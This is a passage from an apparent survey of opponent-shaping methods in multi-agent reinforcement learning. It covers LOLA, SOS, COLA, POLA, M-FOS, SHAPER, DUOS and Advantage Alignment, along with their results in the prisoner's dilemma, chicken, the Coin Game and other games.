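2u − (u + v)² and 2v − (u + v)².

Each rider would like to pedal forward, but both lose if their efforts, u and v, don't roughly cancel. Both riders have the same selfish gradient, 2 − 2(u + v), so two selfish learners stop once u + v = 1, where their payoffs sum to zero.

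LOLA learners do not stay at this point. If the first rider pedals harder, the second rider's gradient falls, so the formula predicts that the second rider will ease off, which would benefit the first. The shaping term for u is +4η, although the selfish gradient is zero. The same holds for the second rider, so both pedal harder instead of easing off. With a step size of 0.1, they end up at u + v = 4/3, where each loses 4/9 on average. Letcher and colleagues call this behavior "arrogant".

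One remedy is to remove the shaping term and keep the other two. The resulting method, LookAhead, stops where selfish learners would, but its learners mostly defected in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Predicting the opponent's step is therefore not enough for cooperation, and the learner also has to account for its own influence on that step.

Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) multiplies the shaping term by a factor p between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every update. Two rules determine p:

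- The full update must not point against the LookAhead update. If the shaping term would reverse the direction, p shrinks until it no longer does.
- Where the selfish gradients are close to zero, p shrinks with them, so that shaping fades out near a resting point.

Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS learners with small enough steps settle at a stable resting point if they start close to it, and that they can settle only where the selfish gradients are zero. LOLA has neither guarantee. In 300 runs of the prisoner's dilemma, SOS reached tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA and earned almost the same. In the tandem game, SOS avoided the loss of 4/9.

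However, a stable resting point isn't necessarily a good one. Letcher and colleagues kept the zone in which shaping fades very small in the prisoner's dilemma to avoid settling at poor resting points. LOLA's tendency to leave resting points is harmful in the tandem game, but it is what the players need when they are both defecting.

Hutter found two further weaknesses in SOS. In chicken, its first-order version crashed just as LOLA did. The first rule compares the update with LookAhead, which may already predict that the opponent will give in. In the tandem game, a LOLA learner exploited an SOS learner. Two SOS learners did better than two LOLA learners, but LOLA was the better choice against either. Two people who each had to pick a learning rule for their program would therefore face a prisoner's dilemma in which choosing LOLA is defection.

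The original SOS also used a single value of p for both players, which requires some coordination between them. Hutter let each player calculate its own p, and the convergence guarantee still holds.

### When both learners are shapers

LOLA predicts that the opponent will take a selfish learning step. This prediction is wrong if the opponent also uses LOLA. Researchers suspected that this error caused the arrogant behavior, and Willi and colleagues tested that explanation.

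The first idea was to use higher levels of LOLA. Second-order LOLA assumes its opponent uses LOLA, third-order LOLA assumes a second-order opponent, and so on. If the updates converge as the levels increase, the limit is consistent, meaning that each learner correctly predicts the other's update. But they don't always converge. In the tandem game with a step size of 1, the inconsistency between predicted and actual updates grew from 128 for ordinary LOLA to 131,072 for the sixth level. Each level also requires higher derivatives, which take a lot of computation.

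Consistent LOLA, or COLA, looks for the consistent updates directly. Let f be the learner's update and g the opponent's. The two are consistent if

f = η × the gradient, for the learner, of V(θ, φ + g), and
g = η × the gradient, for the opponent, of W(θ + f, φ),

for every pair of strategies. COLA represents f and g by two neural networks and trains them on randomly chosen pairs of strategies to make the two sides of each equation match. The trained networks then supply the updates while the players learn the game.

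COLA worked with larger step sizes than LOLA did. In matching pennies with a step size of 10, COLA converged, while LOLA and SOS mostly failed to. Willi and colleagues also tried a small ultimatum game, in which one player can offer to split $10 either evenly or $8 to $2. With a large step size, only COLA reliably reached the even split. With a small one, every method ended with the uneven split.

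Step size mattered in the same way in the prisoner's dilemma. At a step size of 0.03, all the methods ended in mutual defection, but at 1, COLA learned a strategy like tit-for-tat but noisier, and came close to the highest possible total payoff. The trained networks were far from perfectly consistent in this game, though much closer to consistency than the higher levels of LOLA.

Willi and colleagues proved that even perfectly consistent updates can push players away from good resting points. In the tandem game, COLA didn't stop where selfish learners would. The mistaken prediction is therefore not the cause of the arrogance, or at least not the only one. COLA also predicts that the opponent is a shaper of the same kind, which is wrong if the opponent is selfish.

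### The same behavior, a different update

Another weakness of LOLA is that its update depends on the numbers that describe a strategy as well as on the strategy itself. This problem becomes serious with neural networks.

The worked example described the opponent by its probability of cooperating, z. Many programs use the log-odds, ln(z/(1 − z)), because it can take any value. At z = 0.5, a small change in the log-odds changes z by a quarter of that amount. This factor enters the shaping term twice, once in the opponent's predicted step and once in the effect of that step on the learner. The term shrinks from 4η to η/4, so x starts to rise at a step size of 2 instead of 0.125.

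A larger assumed step size would make up for this at z = 0.5 but not elsewhere. Suppose the opponent cooperates only 1% of the time, with x and y still equal. The threshold is 0.0025 if the opponent adjusts its probability, which makes it very easy to shape, but about 25 if it adjusts its log-odds. A learner that sees only the opponent's moves can't tell which of the two the opponent is adjusting.

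Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, showed in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that LOLA's result can depend on how a strategy is represented. They gave the same neural network two different sets of weights that produced identical behavior, and a single LOLA update led to two very different strategies. They also compared ways of representing memory-one strategies, with 20 runs each. With one number per situation and well-chosen settings, LOLA always found tit-for-tat. With neural networks, it failed when the benefit of cooperation was low, and often ended in constant defection. When they kept one number per situation but mixed the numbers together reversibly, LOLA never found tit-for-tat, although exactly the same strategies were available.

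Their remedy, proximal LOLA or POLA, measures the size of an update by how much it changes the player's behavior. The learner looks for the new strategy that gives the highest value of

payoff after the opponent's response − β × change in the learner's own behavior,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. It predicts that the opponent will choose its response in the same way, by weighing its own payoff against a penalty for changing its behavior. Parameters appear nowhere in this rule except through the behavior they produce. Zhao and colleagues proved that two players who behave the same before the update will also behave the same after it, provided the best choice is unique.

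This problem is usually too hard to solve exactly, so practical versions take many small gradient steps toward the solution. In the memory-one game, POLA found tit-for-tat both with and without neural networks, and mostly did so with the scrambled numbers too.

Zhao and colleagues then gave the networks the full history of the game. LOLA pairs sometimes learned to reciprocate but often ended up defecting. POLA pairs almost always cooperated with each other, but they defected against a constant defector, so they hadn't learned to cooperate with everybody. In the Coin Game, POLA learners likewise scored close to the maximum for two cooperators and avoided exploitation by a program that went for every coin. Fitting a model to the opponent's moves made almost no difference in the prisoner's dilemma and slightly reduced cooperation in the Coin Game.

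A learner that shapes its opponent more reliably can leave that opponent worse off. When Lee and colleagues matched a version of POLA with a selfish learner in Axelrod's game, POLA averaged 3.75 a round, more than it would have got from mutual cooperation. The selfish learner averaged 1.26, not much above the 1 it would have got from mutual defection. Against the same kind of opponent, LOLA averaged 2.90 and the opponent averaged 2.60.

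POLA also needs much more computation, because each update may require a large number of simulated games. Its predictions are still inconsistent when two POLA learners play each other, while SOS and COLA still depend on how the players describe their strategies.

### What each method has to know

All four methods need more information than Godfather or an extortioner, which can ignore how the opponent learns.

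| Method | Predicted response of the opponent | Information about the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | One selfish gradient step | Payoffs, step size, and either its parameters or a model fitted to its moves |
| SOS | One selfish gradient step | Payoffs, step size and parameters |
| COLA | The update of another consistent shaper | Payoffs, parameters, gradients and step size |
| POLA | A selfish update with a penalty for changing behavior | Payoffs, strength of the penalty, and either its strategy or a model fitted to its moves |

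The sample-based versions of LOLA and POLA also need a way to play out many games between updates. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the learner has a perfect simulator of the game.

A fitted model estimates only the opponent's strategy, so the learner must still know what the opponent is trying to maximize. A wrong guess about the opponent's payoffs can make the shaping term point in the wrong direction. This is an obstacle outside the laboratory, where a company might observe a competitor's prices but not its costs or software.

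LOLA came second and a version of POLA fifth among nine learners in Lee and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma tournament, but researchers now mostly treat these methods as forerunners. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes LOLA as short-sighted compared with methods that learn to shape opponents over many rounds, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) prefers a method based on value estimates because it scales to larger models.

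## Learning over many rounds how to shape an opponent

LOLA and its successors calculate the opponent's next learning step. A program can instead treat the opponent's whole course of learning as part of its environment and learn by trial and error which behavior brings the most total reward over that course. It trains against opponents that start from scratch and update many times. This method needs no formula for how the opponent learns, but it does need a very large number of practice opponents.

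### A game above the game

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, describe the problem as a second game above the first. Call one repeated game a match. A lifetime is a series of matches, 100 in their experiments, with both players changing strategy after each one. Their program, M-FOS, makes one decision per match:

- The state is the pair of strategies that the players used in the previous match.
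- The action is M-FOS's strategy for the next match.
- The reward is what M-FOS earns in that match.

The opponent's learning rule determines how its strategy changes from match to match, so M-FOS observes the rule's effects without needing the rule itself. Because M-FOS maximizes its total reward over the lifetime, it can accept a loss early on if that changes the opponent's strategy in a way that earns M-FOS more reward later.

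Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, and with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly copies the most successful networks with random changes. They reported the better of the two results. When Lee and colleagues reproduced the PPO version, they trained it on about 4.2 million lifetimes.

The table shows average payoffs per round in the same donation game as the LOLA experiments, again with the 2 added back.

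| Pairing | First player earns | Second player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish learners | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LOLA against a selfish learner | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| M-FOS against a selfish learner | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| M-FOS against LOLA | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| Two copies of M-FOS | 0.99 | 0.99 |

We can infer from the two payoffs in the donation game that the selfish learner cooperated about 95% of the time and M-FOS about 40%. The learner earned less than the 0 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between an extortionate strategy and plain defection. The learner responded to each change only in small steps, so M-FOS profited from the delay.

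To remove that advantage, Lu and colleagues built an opponent that saw M-FOS's next strategy in advance and took a thousand gradient steps toward the best response to it. M-FOS still earned an average of 1.29, using a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion. If the opponent cooperated in every round, M-FOS must have cooperated in 71% of them, and the opponent earned an average of 0.42.

Only the version of M-FOS trained with the genetic algorithm exploited LOLA. The PPO version and LOLA earned 0.97 and 0.98, which is close to full cooperation. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately against each type of opponent, whereas Lee and colleagues trained it only on selfish learners and then matched it with a version of LOLA in Axelrod's game. The two averaged 1.66 and 1.53, both far below the 3 they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

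When two copies of M-FOS learn together, the outcome depends heavily on where they start, as it does with two selfish learners. Lu and colleagues therefore trained each copy against only selfish opponents at first, then gradually replaced them with the other copy. The copies ended up playing something close to tit-for-tat.

In chicken, moving first mattered more than looking ahead. Both players got 0 if they both swerved and −100 if they crashed. If only one swerved, that player got −1 and the other got 1. After a single update, LOLA usually drove straight whatever its opponent did, and two LOLA learners averaged −86. M-FOS normally had to play its first match with a random strategy. By the time it could choose a strategy, LOLA was already committed to driving straight, so M-FOS gave way and earned −0.94. When M-FOS could choose its first strategy, it earned 0.5 and LOLA earned −1.5. Only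 crashes lower the players' combined payoff, so these last two figures imply a crash in about one round in 200.

In the Coin Game, M-FOS had access only to how the previous match had gone, not to the opponent's strategy. It earned 44 points against a selfish learner, which lost 25. Two selfish learners playing each other earned about 4 points each, and two copies of M-FOS earned about 21 each.

### The Good Shepherd and SHAPER

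M-FOS changes its strategy after every match, whereas *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) looks for the best single strategy to hold fixed while the opponent learns. An inner loop runs the opponent through 50 learning steps against that strategy, and an outer loop then adjusts the strategy to raise its total payoff over those steps. In 12 games, the resulting strategy did as well as the best of several familiar strategies, including tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. In the prisoner's dilemma, it did clearly better.

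They also gave the program a different goal, the welfare of the other players. Four people each receive some money and decide how much of it to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60%, and the program decides how to divide it. With an equal split, each coin returns only 0.4 coins to the person who contributed it, so each person does better by keeping the money. The trained program achieved higher welfare than equal, random and proportional splits, both with artificial learners and with 236 groups of people. Balaguer and colleagues discarded 39% of the responses because many people dropped out. Under a proportional split, each person already does best by giving everything. So with artificial learners, the program can only have beaten that split by getting them to contribute sooner.

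A fixed strategy can't respond to what the opponent has learned. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHAPER, a single network whose memory persists from one match to the next. It can react within a match, like tit-for-tat, and also track how the opponent has changed between matches. M-FOS needs two networks to do both.

To test whether memory between matches helps, Khan and colleagues made the opponent stop learning after two matches, which removed any reason to keep influencing it. SHAPER then switched to exploiting whatever strategy the opponent was stuck with. It averaged 1.2 on the donation-game scale, compared with 0.75 for a version without that memory.

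They also found a weakness in the Coin Game as a test. The Good Shepherd, which keeps no record of who took which coin, did as well there as SHAPER. The positions of the players and coins often show what has just happened, so a program can punish defection without keeping a record of it.

### Crediting a move for its effect on learning

A selfish learner usually plays many copies of a match in parallel and makes one update from all of them. This creates a problem for a shaper that learns from sampled play, which Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) solved in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. Like SHAPER, their learner is one network with a long memory, but they train it by policy gradient, which makes a move more likely when high payoffs follow it, so they must choose which payoffs to count.

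Suppose there are B parallel copies. A move in one copy affects the shaper's payoff in the rest of that match. It also slightly changes the learner's next update, which affects all B copies from then on. Meulemans and colleagues derived the correct credit for a move as

(1/B) × payoff in the rest of this match + average payoff per copy in all later matches.

They then add up the contributions of all the copies instead of averaging them.

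For example, suppose that B = 16 and that one act of cooperation lowers the shaper's payoff by 1 now but raises its later payoff by 0.1 in every copy. The move is worthwhile because the shaper loses 1 and gains 1.6 in total. The formula gives a positive value, −1/16 + 0.1. M-FOS's policy-gradient version leaves out the factor 1/B in the first part, so the same move scores −1 + 0.1 = −0.9, and the shaper learns to avoid it. Looking at each copy separately leads to the same mistake. The error grows with the number of copies the learner uses.

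In a prisoner's dilemma with 16 copies, learners trained with the correct formula got selfish opponents to cooperate early in a lifetime and exploited them toward the end. Learners trained with M-FOS's formula defected from the start. M-FOS had succeeded in this game earlier because it calculated each match's payoff exactly, which avoided the problem.

Meulemans and colleagues then trained groups in which each learning-aware player met a selfish learner three times out of four and another learning-aware player otherwise, without being told which. With the correct formula, the learning-aware players cooperated with each other and extorted the selfish ones. With M-FOS's formula, the whole group defected. When the two kinds of learning-aware player met, both averaged about 0.85, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation.

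### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues studied the puzzle of why two players who each learned to exploit others would cooperate with each other. They used memory-one strategies in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, where they could calculate all payoffs exactly.

A learning-aware player that plays only against selfish learners learns to extort them, even if it begins by always defecting. Its final strategy closely resembles Press and Dyson's extortion strategy. When two such extortioners then learn against each other, they move toward cooperation, because each gives the other a reason to cooperate more.

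The cooperation condition shows why. Suppose both extortioners cooperate with probability x = 0.75 after the other cooperates and y = 0 after it defects. Since x − y is larger than c/b = 0.5, each earns more by cooperating more often. In this experiment, learning-aware players follow the ordinary selfish gradient against each other. If they take small steps and there is almost no discounting, y starts to rise, and x rises with it, until both players always return cooperation and forgive one defection in four. So learning to extort brings both players to a point where cooperation pays, and selfish learning then makes them cooperate more.

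Two learning-aware players who meet only each other never reach that point. In this experiment they are two selfish learners, and they defect. They need the two incentives that a mixed population provides, where they do better by extorting selfish learners and by being less extortionate towards other learning-aware players.

For the same reason, constant defection isn't an equilibrium in the mixed population. Suppose all learning-aware players always defect, and one of them starts cooperating after its opponent has cooperated. This doesn't change its payoff against the other learning-aware players, because they never cooperate. Against selfish learners, which start with random strategies, it encourages cooperation that benefits the player. At first, the player has an incentive to change only this one of its five probabilities. Once the other learning-aware players also reward cooperation,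 they benefit from opening with cooperation too, and they move to full cooperation with each other.

Strict tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium in this population either, because a slightly different strategy gets selfish learners to cooperate faster. The learning-aware players who adopt that strategy still cooperate fully with each other.

Meulemans and colleagues use the same explanation for LOLA. A LOLA learner simulates a selfish learner that starts from its opponent's current strategy. If it simulates only a few steps, the simulated opponent stays close to the real one, so LOLA responds both to a learner it can influence and to another would-be extortioner. If it simulates 20 steps, the simulated opponent changes so much that only the incentive to extort remains. Two such learners did badly because each tried to extort the other. A new selfish learner did cooperate with the finished strategy,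 but on unfair terms. Adding the ordinary selfish gradient back into the update made the two LOLA learners cooperate much more.

The evidence for mixed populations is weaker once the players are neural networks. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method, since no code was available. Their version exploited selfish learners as expected, but training in a mixed population didn't produce the reported cooperation. Their measure of how much of the effect they had recovered came out at 0.035, and they had set the pass mark at 0.5. They may have missed some detail of the original, but the calculation with memory-one strategies doesn't depend on such details.

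### An update rule that sees only its own experience

M-FOS needs access to the opponent's strategy in matrix games, and SHAPER is one large network in which the strategy and the way it changes are inseparable. Lee and colleagues' program, DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), separates the two. A small network holds the strategy, and another network, the update rule, changes it after each match of 20 rounds.

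The update rule considers each of five situations, the opening round and the four possible outcomes of the previous round. For each, it receives four numbers:

- how often the situation came up in the last match
- how often the opponent cooperated in it
- DUOS's own probability of cooperating in it
- DUOS's average payoff in it

The rule also receives DUOS's own payoff table and keeps a memory of earlier matches, but it has no access to the opponent's strategy, payoffs or learning rule. It then raises or lowers the log-odds of cooperating in each situation by at most 1. After training, the rule stays fixed, and DUOS starts every lifetime with a random strategy.

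Lee and colleagues trained the rule on lifetimes of 100 matches. They added random noise to the rule's changes and made a change more likely if the strategies that followed earned more than in other lifetimes with the same start. Unlike LOLA, this method doesn't require differentiating through the opponent's learning. Of the training opponents, 40% were copies of DUOS, 40% were selfish learners, and the rest always cooperated or always defected. In each of six further rounds, they trained new opponents to exploit the current rule, then trained the rule against them.

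In a test, DUOS played 50 matches of Axelrod's game against a selfish learner that learned faster than any it had faced in training. Both players began by cooperating in about half of the rounds. By the last match, the selfish learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Over all 50 matches, DUOS averaged 3.96 points per round and the learner 0.90, less than the 1 point it would have got from mutual defection.

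DUOS's final strategy wouldn't have had this effect if DUOS had used it throughout. When Lee and colleagues held that strategy fixed from the first match, the selfish learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS averaged 1.42 and the learner 1.15. So the order in which DUOS changed its strategy produced the cooperation and left the learner worse off. To win a selfish learner's cooperation, a fixed strategy would have to reward cooperation much more than DUOS's final strategy does.

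Two copies of DUOS learned to cooperate with each other. Both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over their lifetime and in 99.8% by the end. Copies from separate training runs did about equally well together, so their cooperation didn't depend on identical rules.

But the cooperation between copies comes only partly from self-interest. When a copy played another copy in training, Lee and colleagues credited each with the average of the two payoffs. A copy therefore gained from exploiting the other only if their total payoff rose, and in Axelrod's game mutual cooperation has the highest total. Against every other opponent, they credited DUOS with only its own payoff.

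### The tournament

Lee and colleagues entered DUOS in tournaments of five games against other shapers and selfish learners. The scores are average payoffs per round, or per step in the Coin Game, and exclude matches between copies.

| Game | DUOS's rank | DUOS's score | Best other score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1st of 9 | 2.18 | 1.96 (LOLA) |
| Matching pennies | 2nd of 7 | 0.07 | 0.12 (SHAPER) |
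| Chicken | 3rd of 7 | 1.52 | 1.56 (Reciprocator) |
| Stag hunt | 5th of 7 | 3.42 | 3.67 (M-FOS) |
| Coin Game | 3rd of 5 | 0.05 | 0.33 (SHAPER) |

Reciprocator is a method whose reward depends partly on the opponent's returns. Lee and colleagues put all games on a scale from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and found that DUOS averaged 0.82, SHAPER 0.71, M-FOS 0.61 and the selfish learner 0.39. The comparison isn't perfect, because SHAPER narrowly failed their check against its published results in the prisoner's dilemma.

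In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS outscored only two of its eight opponents but had the highest average, much as tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournament without beating any opponent. Its large gain against the selfish learner helped, but it would still have come first without that match, averaging 1.93 to LOLA's 1.83. Most other shapers did badly against one another. For example, M-FOS and SHAPER, which had trained only against selfish learners, earned 1.42 and 1.35 in their match. This fits Meulemans and colleagues' account, in which would-be extortioners become more cooperative only if they also learn from playing each other.

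In chicken and the stag hunt, DUOS used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. In this version of chicken, both players get 3 if they both give way. If only one gives way, it gets 1 and the other gets 4, and if neither does, they crash and both get 0. M-FOS and SHAPER nearly always drove straight ahead, and DUOS didn't give way either. It averaged 0.11 against M-FOS and 0.07 against SHAPER, although giving way would have earned it 1.

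Lee and colleagues also trained a rule on chicken itself and entered it in a tournament without SHAPER. It gave way to M-FOS and earned 0.98 in that match. The rule raised DUOS's average from 1.81 to 2.11, but DUOS fell from first to third because its rivals gained more.

DUOS didn't learn to shape its opponents in the Coin Game. The game has too many situations for DUOS to adjust its play in each one separately, so Lee and colleagues gave it a simpler rule that could only scale the steps of an ordinary selfish learner by a factor between −1 and 1. The factor it learned was always close to 1, which leaves the selfish learner almost unchanged. DUOS still outscored two of its four opponents but lost to M-FOS and SHAPER.

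The extra training against exploiters helped most in matching pennies, where it reduced what a newly trained exploiter could win against DUOS from 0.38 to 0.14 a round. It made no clear difference in the prisoner's dilemma.

### When shaping helps the opponent

The same program can exploit an opponent in one game and help it in another. Khan and colleagues trained three shapers against selfish learners in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and in a version where the players move around a grid. The table lists the shaper's payoff first, and the first column of results again uses the donation-game scale.

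| Shaper | Prisoner's dilemma | Grid version |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 1.9 / −0.8 | 22.4 / 21.5 |
| M-FOS | 1.4 / −0.3 | 15.5 / 23.9 |
| Good Shepherd | 1.0 / 0.7 | 16.2 / 24.4 |
| None (two selfish learners) | 0 / 0 | 5.6 / 5.6 |

In the ordinary game, SHAPER's opponent cooperated almost all the time, while SHAPER cooperated in about one round in ten. The opponent would have done much better by always defecting. The Good Shepherd left its opponent far better off than SHAPER or M-FOS did, and it was the only one of the three that couldn't change its strategy during the lifetime.

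Unlike an extortioner with a fixed strategy, a shaper that keeps changing its strategy doesn't have to leave its opponent any gain. It can promise a reward for cooperation, benefit from that cooperation, and change strategy before the learner adapts. The opponent that could immediately find its best response to M-FOS was much harder to exploit. A slow learner could also protect itself by defecting whenever its average payoff falls below the mutual-defection payoff, much like the safety rule in Powers and Shoham's program.

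In the grid version, players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and the mix they hold determines how they play when they meet. SHAPER picked up almost all the coins early in each lifetime, especially the defect coins. This left the opponent with mostly cooperate coins to collect, and it learned that playing with them was rewarding. This worked partly because SHAPER took away the opponent's chance to defect, which no player can do in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Both players earned about four times as much as two selfish learners did.

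Meulemans and colleagues found a similar benefit in a game about shared resources. Two players pick apples, which grow only if somebody keeps a nearby river clean, and each can "zap" the other to freeze it for a few steps. Their learner got selfish opponents to zap less and clean more. The division of work was unfair, but there were more apples, and the selfish opponents earned more than they did with shapers trained by the other methods. When the learning-aware players also trained with each other, they shared the cleaning more fairly and zapped even less.

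These shapers helped their opponents only when that also raised their own payoffs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* reports that when M-FOS instead maximized the average payoff of both players, it steered every opponent tested to full mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Shaping therefore need not lead to exploitation, but someone has to choose the shaper's goal, and an owner who wants the highest payoff against a selfish opponent would choose a different one.

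The article also suggests that if everyone used M-FOS, the result might be cooperation, since two copies of it can cooperate. But owners of such programs may need ever more powerful learners to avoid exploitation, which would favor those who can afford the computing power. Except possibly for M-FOS itself, none of the programs that the researchers trained against M-FOS learned to give up some of their own payoff to resist extortion, as people sometimes do.

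## Rewarding actions that benefit both players

Advantage Alignment changes one number in the update of an ordinary reinforcement learner. The change makes the learner more likely to choose actions that benefit the opponent if things have been going well for the learner, and less likely if they have been going badly. The method does not need a very large number of practice opponents, as M-FOS does, or have to differentiate through the opponent's learning step, as LOLA does.

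That number is the advantage, which is how much more a player can expect to earn after a particular pair of moves than it earns on average in that situation. If Q is the expected discounted total after those moves and V is the average of Q over all the moves the players might make, the advantage is Q − V.

### An opponent that follows its own estimates

The method builds on an assumption that *LOQA* (Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness; Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) introduced to opponent shaping. A LOQA learner assumes that its opponent chooses each move with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the discounted total reward the opponent can expect after that move. For example, if cooperating is worth 1 more to the opponent than defecting, the opponent would cooperate 73% of the time.

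The learner can influence these values. If it starts answering defection with defection, defecting becomes worth less to the opponent, so the formula predicts that the opponent will defect less. A LOQA learner makes its own successful moves more likely, as an ordinary learner does, but it also adjusts its play to make the opponent's helpful moves more likely. It estimates the value of those moves to the opponent from the games the two have just played, without simulating the opponent's learning.

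The formula looks like multiplicative weights, but this kind of shaping would not work on that algorithm because its totals leave out any later reward for cooperating.

### From the assumption to the update

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced this idea to a short formula. Let A be the learner's advantage in a round and B the opponent's. The derivation has four steps:

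1. Suppose the learner did well in round k, so its advantage A(k) is positive. It would then like the opponent to repeat its move from that round, and the strength of this wish is proportional to A(k).
2. By assumption, the opponent will make the move more often if the move becomes more valuable to it. A number β sets how strongly it responds.
3. The learner can raise that value through what it does in later rounds. Making its own action in round t more likely changes the opponent's expected total in proportion to B(t).
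4. Each action therefore gets credit for every earlier round, and the credit shrinks with distance in time.

The learner then replaces its ordinary advantage A(t) with

A(t) + βδ × [δA(t − 1) + δ²A(t − 2) + ...] × B(t),

where δ is the discount factor. The rest of the learning algorithm stays the same. The added part is called the alignment term, and it takes little extra computation because it involves no second derivatives.

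Duque and colleagues get a formula this short by dropping the requirement that the opponent's probabilities add up to 1. They proved that LOQA's shaping term is the same except for an extra factor of 1 minus the probability of the opponent's chosen move. This factor makes LOQA's term smaller when the opponent was almost certain to make that move. They also proved that, under a restrictive assumption about how the players' parameters affect their behavior, LOLA's update contains similar products of the two players' advantages.

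### Kindness and retaliation

The sign of the alignment term depends on how the learner has been doing and on what its present action does for the opponent.

| Learner's recent advantages | Opponent's present advantage | Effect on the learner's action |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | More likely: it returns a favor |
| Positive | Negative | Less likely: it avoids doing harm |
| Negative | Positive | Less likely: it withholds a favor |
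| Negative | Negative | More likely: it retaliates |

Duque and colleagues call these four cases cooperative, empathetic, vengeful and spiteful.

Suppose two players in the donation game (b = 2, c = 1) toss a coin in every round to decide whether to cooperate. Each earns 0.5 on average, and no move affects later rounds, so a player's advantage is its payoff minus 0.5. Let β = 2 and δ = 0.9.

In round 1, the learner cooperates and the opponent defects. The learner gets −1, an advantage of −1.5. If it cooperates in round 2, it earns 0 on average, an advantage of −0.5, while the opponent earns 1.5, an advantage of 1. The alignment term is 2 × 0.9 × (0.9 × −1.5) × 1 = −2.43. Adding the learner's own advantage of −0.5 gives a total of −2.93 for cooperating. The learner will therefore cooperate less often after a round in which it cooperated and the opponent defected.

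The same calculation for all four possible first rounds gives the following results for cooperating in round 2. Defecting reverses every sign in the last three columns.

| Round 1 (learner's move first) | Learner's advantage in round 1 | Own advantage in round 2 | Alignment term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Learner cooperated, opponent defected | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2.43 | −2.93 |
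| Learner defected, opponent cooperated | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.43 | 1.93 |
| Both defected | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.81 | −1.31 |

The total is positive whenever the opponent cooperated and negative whenever it defected, so the learner moves toward tit-for-tat. If β were below about 1.23, the selfish part would outweigh the rest after mutual cooperation, so the learner would cooperate less in that case too.

The alignment term has no effect on the opening move because there are no earlier actions to reward or punish. At first, the learner therefore has only its selfish incentive, which is to defect. Once the opponent has also learned to reciprocate cooperation, opening with cooperation increases the learner's own reward.

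Duque and colleagues proved that the term is also zero at any Nash equilibrium, because every move that a player still makes there is worth the same to that player. They present this as a guarantee of stability, but mutual defection is an equilibrium too, so two players who always defect would keep defecting. The method therefore depends on the players continuing to try other moves. If the opponent happens to cooperate once, the learner gets an advantage of about 2, which strongly pushes it to cooperate in return.

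### Results with small networks

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOQA learned something close to tit-for-tat. Aghajohari and colleagues noticed that longer training made the strategy worse. Once both players always cooperated, the learner had no defections to respond to and became less likely to retaliate. Advantage Alignment trained networks that could remember the whole game, and their average strategy over ten training runs was also close to tit-for-tat.

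In the Coin Game, LOQA averaged a reward of 0.3 per step when playing a copy of itself, while two players who always cooperate get 0.35. Against a player that always defects, it averaged −0.05, about the same as POLA's −0.03. LOQA needed two hours of training on one graphics processor, compared with eight for POLA.

The gap widened on larger grids, where a player must take several steps in a row to retaliate. Aghajohari and colleagues tested whether each program could both cooperate with copies of itself and hold its own against a player that always defects. LOQA met this standard in every run on grids up to 6 × 6 and in two of three runs at 7 × 7. No run of POLA or M-FOS met it on any grid larger than 3 × 3. The researchers ran those two programs with settings recommended for the small grid, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Duque and colleagues found that Advantage Alignment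 did about as well as LOQA in the Coin Game, but they tested it only on the 3 × 3 grid.

The next test was a negotiation game that LOQA could not easily handle, because players can ask for any amount between 0 and 5 of each item. One player values each item at 5 and the other at 1. If their requests add up to more than 5, they share the item in proportion to what they asked for. Two players who always ask for 5 each get 2.5 from an item they value highly and 0.5 from one they don't, or 1.5 on average. If each left the other's favorite items alone, both would average 2.5.

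Ordinary selfish learners asked for the maximum every time. Learners trained on the sum of both payoffs shared well with each other, but selfish learners exploited them, as happened to McAvoy and colleagues' learner when it pursued only joint payoff. Learners trained with Advantage Alignment shared with copies of themselves and resisted exploitation by constant defectors. However, training was unstable, so Duque and colleagues tested the best version from each run instead of the last. Their results show that the method can find such a strategy, but not that the learners will keep it as training continues.

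### Seven players and six apple bushes

With more than two players, the learner multiplies its own past advantages by the sum of everyone else's present advantages. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses the same formula. Because the formula adds the other players' advantages together, it doesn't distinguish the player who did the harm from the rest.

Duque and colleagues tried this version in Commons Harvest, a game in which seven players pick apples from six bushes. Apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so greedy picking kills the bush. Each player sees only an image of its surroundings and can zap other players. In the tests, five copies of the trained program shared the bushes with two greedy players. The score is the average payoff of the five copies, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a selfish program trained for a very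 long time scores about 1.

Advantage Alignment scored 1.63, and the best of the other methods scored 0.94. This is the most impressive of the small-network results because the margin is large and the game is difficult. But the researchers followed the rules of an earlier contest and tested only the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may score much lower.

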